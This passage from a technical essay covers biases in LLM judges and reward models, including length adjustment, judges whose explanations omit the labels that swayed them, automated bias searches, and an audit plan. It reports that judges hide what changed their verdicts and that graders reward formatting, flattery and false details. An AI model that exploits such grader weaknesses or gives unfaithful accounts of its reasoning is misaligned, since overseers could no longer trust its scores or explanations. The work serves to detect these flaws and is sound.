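A developer who already has thousands of comparisons can estimate a signal's effect without editing any answers. The best-known example is the length-adjusted win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. Like Arena's correction for style, it uses a regression, but on an LLM judge's choices. It predicts how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's.

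Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is 0.405 in log-odds, and the regression attributes 0.3 of that to length. Subtracting the 0.3 gives an adjusted win rate of 52.6%. This adjustment is fair if the judge rewards length itself. If the longer answers won because they were better, it removes a lead the model earned. If half of the 0.3 came from better content, the fair figure would be 56.3%.

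The regression can't distinguish these cases because its coefficient for length reflects c + bd in the earlier model of grades, not c alone. An edit test can estimate c separately, so the developer can subtract only that part. Adjustment is still useful for a quick check of a leaderboard and for old votes that nobody can collect again.

A reward model designed to resist a bias can have a similar problem. Reber and colleagues tested one that NCSOFT had built to avoid several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. It had improved less on length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested, and it may have started to penalise complex answers. Across several reward models, length also had a much smaller effect in the rewriting test than in the simple comparison, so much of what looks like length bias may come from other differences between the long and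 short answers.

### What judges leave out of their explanations

Reading an LLM judge's explanations is easier than running an experiment, but the explanations often omit what changed the verdict. In February 2026, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six older judges 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They attached invented labels to each pair, for example that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. The verdict shift is how much the swap changed the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the first answer. These are some of the results:

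| Judge | Label | Material | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred stories with the recent date but never mentioned the date. In the last row, by contrast, Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping that label hardly changed its verdicts. Whether a grader mentions a cue is therefore not good evidence of whether the cue affected its verdict.

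The percentages are calculated over the explanations for all verdicts, including those the label didn't affect. For a judge with a 9-point shift, accurate explanations might mention the label only about 9% of the time, so a low rate is sometimes appropriate. But this can't explain a 71-point shift with no mentions.

The labels described authors and dates, so tests of effort or enthusiasm might give different results. But display would probably be even harder to detect this way, because a judge swayed by extra headings is likely to call the answer clear or thorough, just as it would an answer that deserved the grade.

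Explanations can still suggest what to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic procedure that flags a factor if changing it alters a model's decisions but the factor never appears in the model's reasoning. The paper tested it on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, but it could also work for grading.

### Searching for unknown biases

An edit test can only find a bias that someone thought to test for. Several recent methods generate candidate biases automatically from human votes, a reward model's scores or a judge's mistakes.

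In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for differences between answers that relate to human votes. They represent the difference in meaning between two answers as a list of numbers, and train a small network to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates how the feature relates to the votes, holding length constant.

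In Arena's votes, predicted win rates were 19 points higher for responses with headings, lists and bold type, and 31 points lower for refusals. In HH-RLHF, they were 14 points lower for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. In Community Alignment, they were 12 points higher for answers that were optimistic and left out criticism. These correlations don't establish bias, but they suggest which features to test by editing responses. They can also guide repairs. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 Arena pairs in which voters had tended to reject a refusal, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

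*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for biases in a reward model directly. A language model reads answers and their rewards, proposes features that may raise the reward, and refines the most promising proposals over several rounds. Three other models then edit answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores answers higher with it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers them without it.

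The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on new prompts. It found, for example, that a leading reward model often preferred answers with extra spaces between words. Another candidate, from questions about invented events, was an uncited quotation attributed to a named official. This led to a follow-up test on the same kind of question, where the reward model preferred answers with specific false details, while Claude chose them only 16% of the time.

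Under that definition of bias, the search can't find a signal that Claude also likes. Flattery and formatting may be such signals, because some LLM judges have strongly favoured them. The search also works best when a feature is fairly common in the sampled answers, so it may miss habits the policy hasn't developed yet. A developer should repeat it on answers from later in training.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find new biases in LLM judges. The researchers rewrite incorrect answers to show known biases. When a rewrite fools the judge, they ask it to explain its choice in more depth, and another model uses the explanations to name possible new biases. They test each one by rewriting the incorrect answers in a set of questions with objectively correct answers. They found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open models, and the rewrites raised error rates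 by 6.9 points on average.

Some of those biases may be spurious, because Lai and colleagues accept a candidate bias if the judge's error rate rises at all, even by chance, and they compare rewritten answers with unrewritten ones. Errors rose most in mathematics, where the judges had originally been most accurate. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that display matters more when work is harder to check, because the judges were already close to guessing on some other subjects and had less room to get worse.

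### An audit plan before training

For a grader that a developer is about to use in training, the audit could run in this order:

1. Write down what the grade is supposed to measure, and whether tone or length is part of it. Decide how large a shift would be unacceptable before seeing any results.
2. List the signals to test. Start with length, formatting, enthusiasm, flattery and claims of completeness, then add candidates from an automatic search of the preference data and of the policy's own answers.
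3. Collect at least 200 outputs of known quality from the kinds of tasks the policy will train on. Include plenty of failed work, because a bonus that turns a fail into a pass is especially harmful.
4. Edit one signal at a time, in both directions, and rewrite each edited version back again. Use at least two rewriting models from outside the judge's family.
5. Check that the content is unchanged, by running tests where possible and by reading a sample of the pairs. Discard the pairs that fail.
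6. Grade the versions blind with the exact prompt, rubric and settings planned for training. Report the average shift and its confidence interval for each signal, separately for correct and incorrect work, for each direction and for each rewriting model.
7. If a shift is too large, change the rubric, the judge or the reward model's training data. Repeat the test with new outputs and new edits, since a repair may have worked only on the old ones, and check that the grader still ranks good work above bad.
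8. Run a short trial of training, and track how often each signal appears in the policy's answers. Regrade a sample with a panel of stronger judges, and investigate if the training grades keep rising while the panel's do not.
9. Repeat the search and the edit tests on answers from later in training, and whenever the judge, its prompt or the rubric changes.
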